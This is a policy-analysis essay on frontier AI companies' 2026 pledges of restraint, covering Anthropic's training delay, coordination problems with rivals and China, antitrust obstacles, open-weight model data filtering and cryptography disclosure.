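In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, described the companies' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wanted to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. Both were also preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the days after the statements. Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. The delay postponed a large financial gain, so it is better evidence of sincerity than a social media post, though a company may have other reasons to wait.

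Competition from China limits how much American companies think they can slow down. Amodei argues that they can safely give up no more than their lead over Chinese developers. Suppose the lead is six months, and the American companies slow to three quarters of their present speed while their Chinese rivals match the Americans' present speed. The lead would shrink by a quarter of a month every month and be gone in two years. If the Chinese companies slowed down as well, the American companies could keep to the slower pace much longer. But Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

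Antitrust law is a less obvious obstacle, because it generally forbids competitors to agree to limit supply, which usually raises prices. A court could see an agreement between AI companies to release better models more slowly as much the same thing, whatever its purpose. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before working on safety. They can both be right, since a company can let in evaluators or delay its own model without any agreement, while an agreement among rivals to slow down is legally riskier.

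Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected that an exemption would let a few commercially aligned companies in one country write the rules for everybody. Gomez has a business interest in opposing limits set by larger competitors, but his objection is serious because established companies could choose limits that are easy for them to meet and hard for newcomers. The successful commons Ostrom studied were run by their users, but those users usually could not impose their rules on the rest of the world.

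President Donald Trump at first rejected the slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The White House later issued its accord on evaluators and set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Neither limits the pace of AI development, but they made checking and communication somewhat easier.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their statements were either a bid to shape regulation in their favour or an election stunt. The challenge is fair to companies that said they could act alone, but less fair to a company that offers to stop if others do, because such an offer can be sincere and still never take effect. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* criticises a June 2026 Anthropic pledge that applied only if every rival did the same. It argues that Anthropic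 would never have to keep the pledge because at least one rival would never agree.

### Six weeks for one company

Anthropic took up something like Sacks's dare on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it had postponed *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No particular incident had caused the delay, and it did not depend on what rivals did. Anthropic also held back some newer models from general release until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes later models more capable, though safety and security research could start at once.

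According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the company moved dozens of engineers from improving model capabilities to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees to follow. It also fixed over 18,000 internal security weaknesses and moved the training of sensitive models to isolated computers, where the models are harder to steal. Smaller experiments continued, making up for part of the lost time.

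A six-week delay at one company probably postpones dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks, because its rivals keep working. The postponement would be longer if the rivals delayed too.

Besides time, the delay gives Anthropic better security for its models, which would be useful even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later. But one company's delay does little to protect a shared safeguard. A leading company may make a real sacrifice by holding back yet hardly change how much time everyone else has to prepare.

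It is difficult to say how much Anthropic lost by delaying. The Tech Trenches post points out that no outsider saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November. Its shares started trading ten days later and rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement. But funds that track a stock index also had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay.

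The same post contains better evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the document it filed before selling shares, where it warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Because a false statement in such a filing could bring legal penalties, securities law can make a company's claims about restraint somewhat more credible, even when nobody can inspect its computers. Rivals still can't tell from the filing whether six weeks was the right length or whether the company would have needed some of that time anyway.

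Anthropic also wants a law requiring every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for this kind of research, about four to six times as long as Anthropic waits on its own. The difference roughly indicates how much longer the company is willing to wait if its rivals must wait too. Amodei says only a law can ensure wide compliance.

OpenAI responded within hours with a different kind of proposal. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested flexible limits on how much smarter than humans AI should be allowed to become. Unlike a delay, such a limit has little effect on a company until its AI gets near it.

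### Whether good practice attracts imitators

Amodei thinks rivals might follow without a law, through what he calls a "race to the top". Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

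If restraint attracts better staff and loyal customers, it changes the payoffs. In the five-deployer example, overuse is worth 2 more than restraint, so a deployer that gained more than 2 from these benefits would hold back without any agreement, and others would imitate it. The effect should be strongest for practices that applicants can see and that require little sacrifice, such as publishing a safety report. It would have to be far stronger to make a company give up months of progress.

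thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, raises two objections. Job applicants may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give other companies a false idea of its importance. And a company that stays in the lead to influence others also gives them a reason to race. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, but thinks a leader can pull others upwards with more force.

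Amodei says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. For example, it held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. thezvi agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that in some cases it may have had little choice.

### Capabilities that weaken other people's defences

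A promise to go slower protects other people only indirectly. Some companies have also limited particular AI abilities that could weaken protections everyone uses, such as the security of ordinary software.

The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October, and accepted a lower score on a hacking test as a result.

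The restraint matters because Kimi is an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run. Moonshot can't withdraw it or monitor how people use it, so leaving material out of its training is one of the few precautions that apply to every copy. A skilled user could undo this precaution by training the model on the missing material. Because the weights are public, anyone can easily check part of the promise by measuring what the model can do, but outsiders can't confirm how much better it would have done with the missing material.

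Most customers don't want help with hacking, so limiting this one ability probably loses Moonshot little business. The limit is still a precaution by a Chinese developer, which qualifies Berkowitz's remark in September that nobody in China was having American-style second thoughts.

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, is a more fully shared safeguard because banks, governments and AI companies all depend on the same few methods, and replacing a broken one takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses using their models and told the US government. In a *Joint statement* on 5 December 2026, they said they had restricted access to these findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause in the research.

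The two rivals gave up some scientific credit and perhaps some customers, but no other loss is visible so far. Outsiders can't check who has access to the findings. A government agency that knows about the weaknesses can more easily notice if they spread, which neither company could do for the other by itself.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues for careful disclosure but against slowing research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she warns that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Finding a weakness does not harm the safeguard unless someone uses it in an attack, and defenders can prepare only for attacks they know about.

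The strength of this argument depends on how soon someone else would find the same weakness. Suppose a method takes three years to replace, and a hostile group would find the flaw in one year. If friendly researchers find it today, users are exposed for two years. If those researchers pause and learn of the flaw only when the hostile group uses it, users are exposed for three. But if nobody else would find it for ten years, research today gives defenders little time that they need, and it creates a secret that could leak. With several companies and countries building models of similar ability, the short interval seems more likely, which favours Goldwasser's position. It also favours restricting access, because a published attack would give everyone the secret before anyone had replaced the method.

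### Too few rounds to see a norm

Only 12 weeks separate the September statements from the joint statement on cryptography, and Anthropic released new models on two dates in that period, 48 days apart. If each release date counts as one round of the game, there have been two rounds. A group that broke its norm in one round out of ten would still get through two rounds without a breach 81% of the time. The chance of that group having no breaches would fall below 10% only after 22 rounds, which would take almost three years at this pace.

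Even a long record of kept promises would mean little if nobody had defined what counts as breaking one. The chief executives agreed on a slower pace but didn't specify a common speed, so a company could release models as often as before and still say it was pacing itself. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, pledges did little to help the students when nobody knew how much the group needed to contribute.

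The companies also had reasons to hold back that didn't depend on trusting each other. Legislators were threatening to act, elections were less than two months away, and Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid harsher rules. Restraint under such pressure can do real good, but it may end when the pressure does. A restraint norm also requires a belief that rivals will hold back, and Anthropic's most definite measures did not rest on that belief.

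Anthropic plans to start the postponed training in January 2027, which will be an early test of these promises. Amodei has said that the company will wait longer if its security work isn't ready. If it does wait while a competitor releases a stronger model, and the evaluators inside both companies confirm this, that will be better evidence of restraint than any of the statements made in September.
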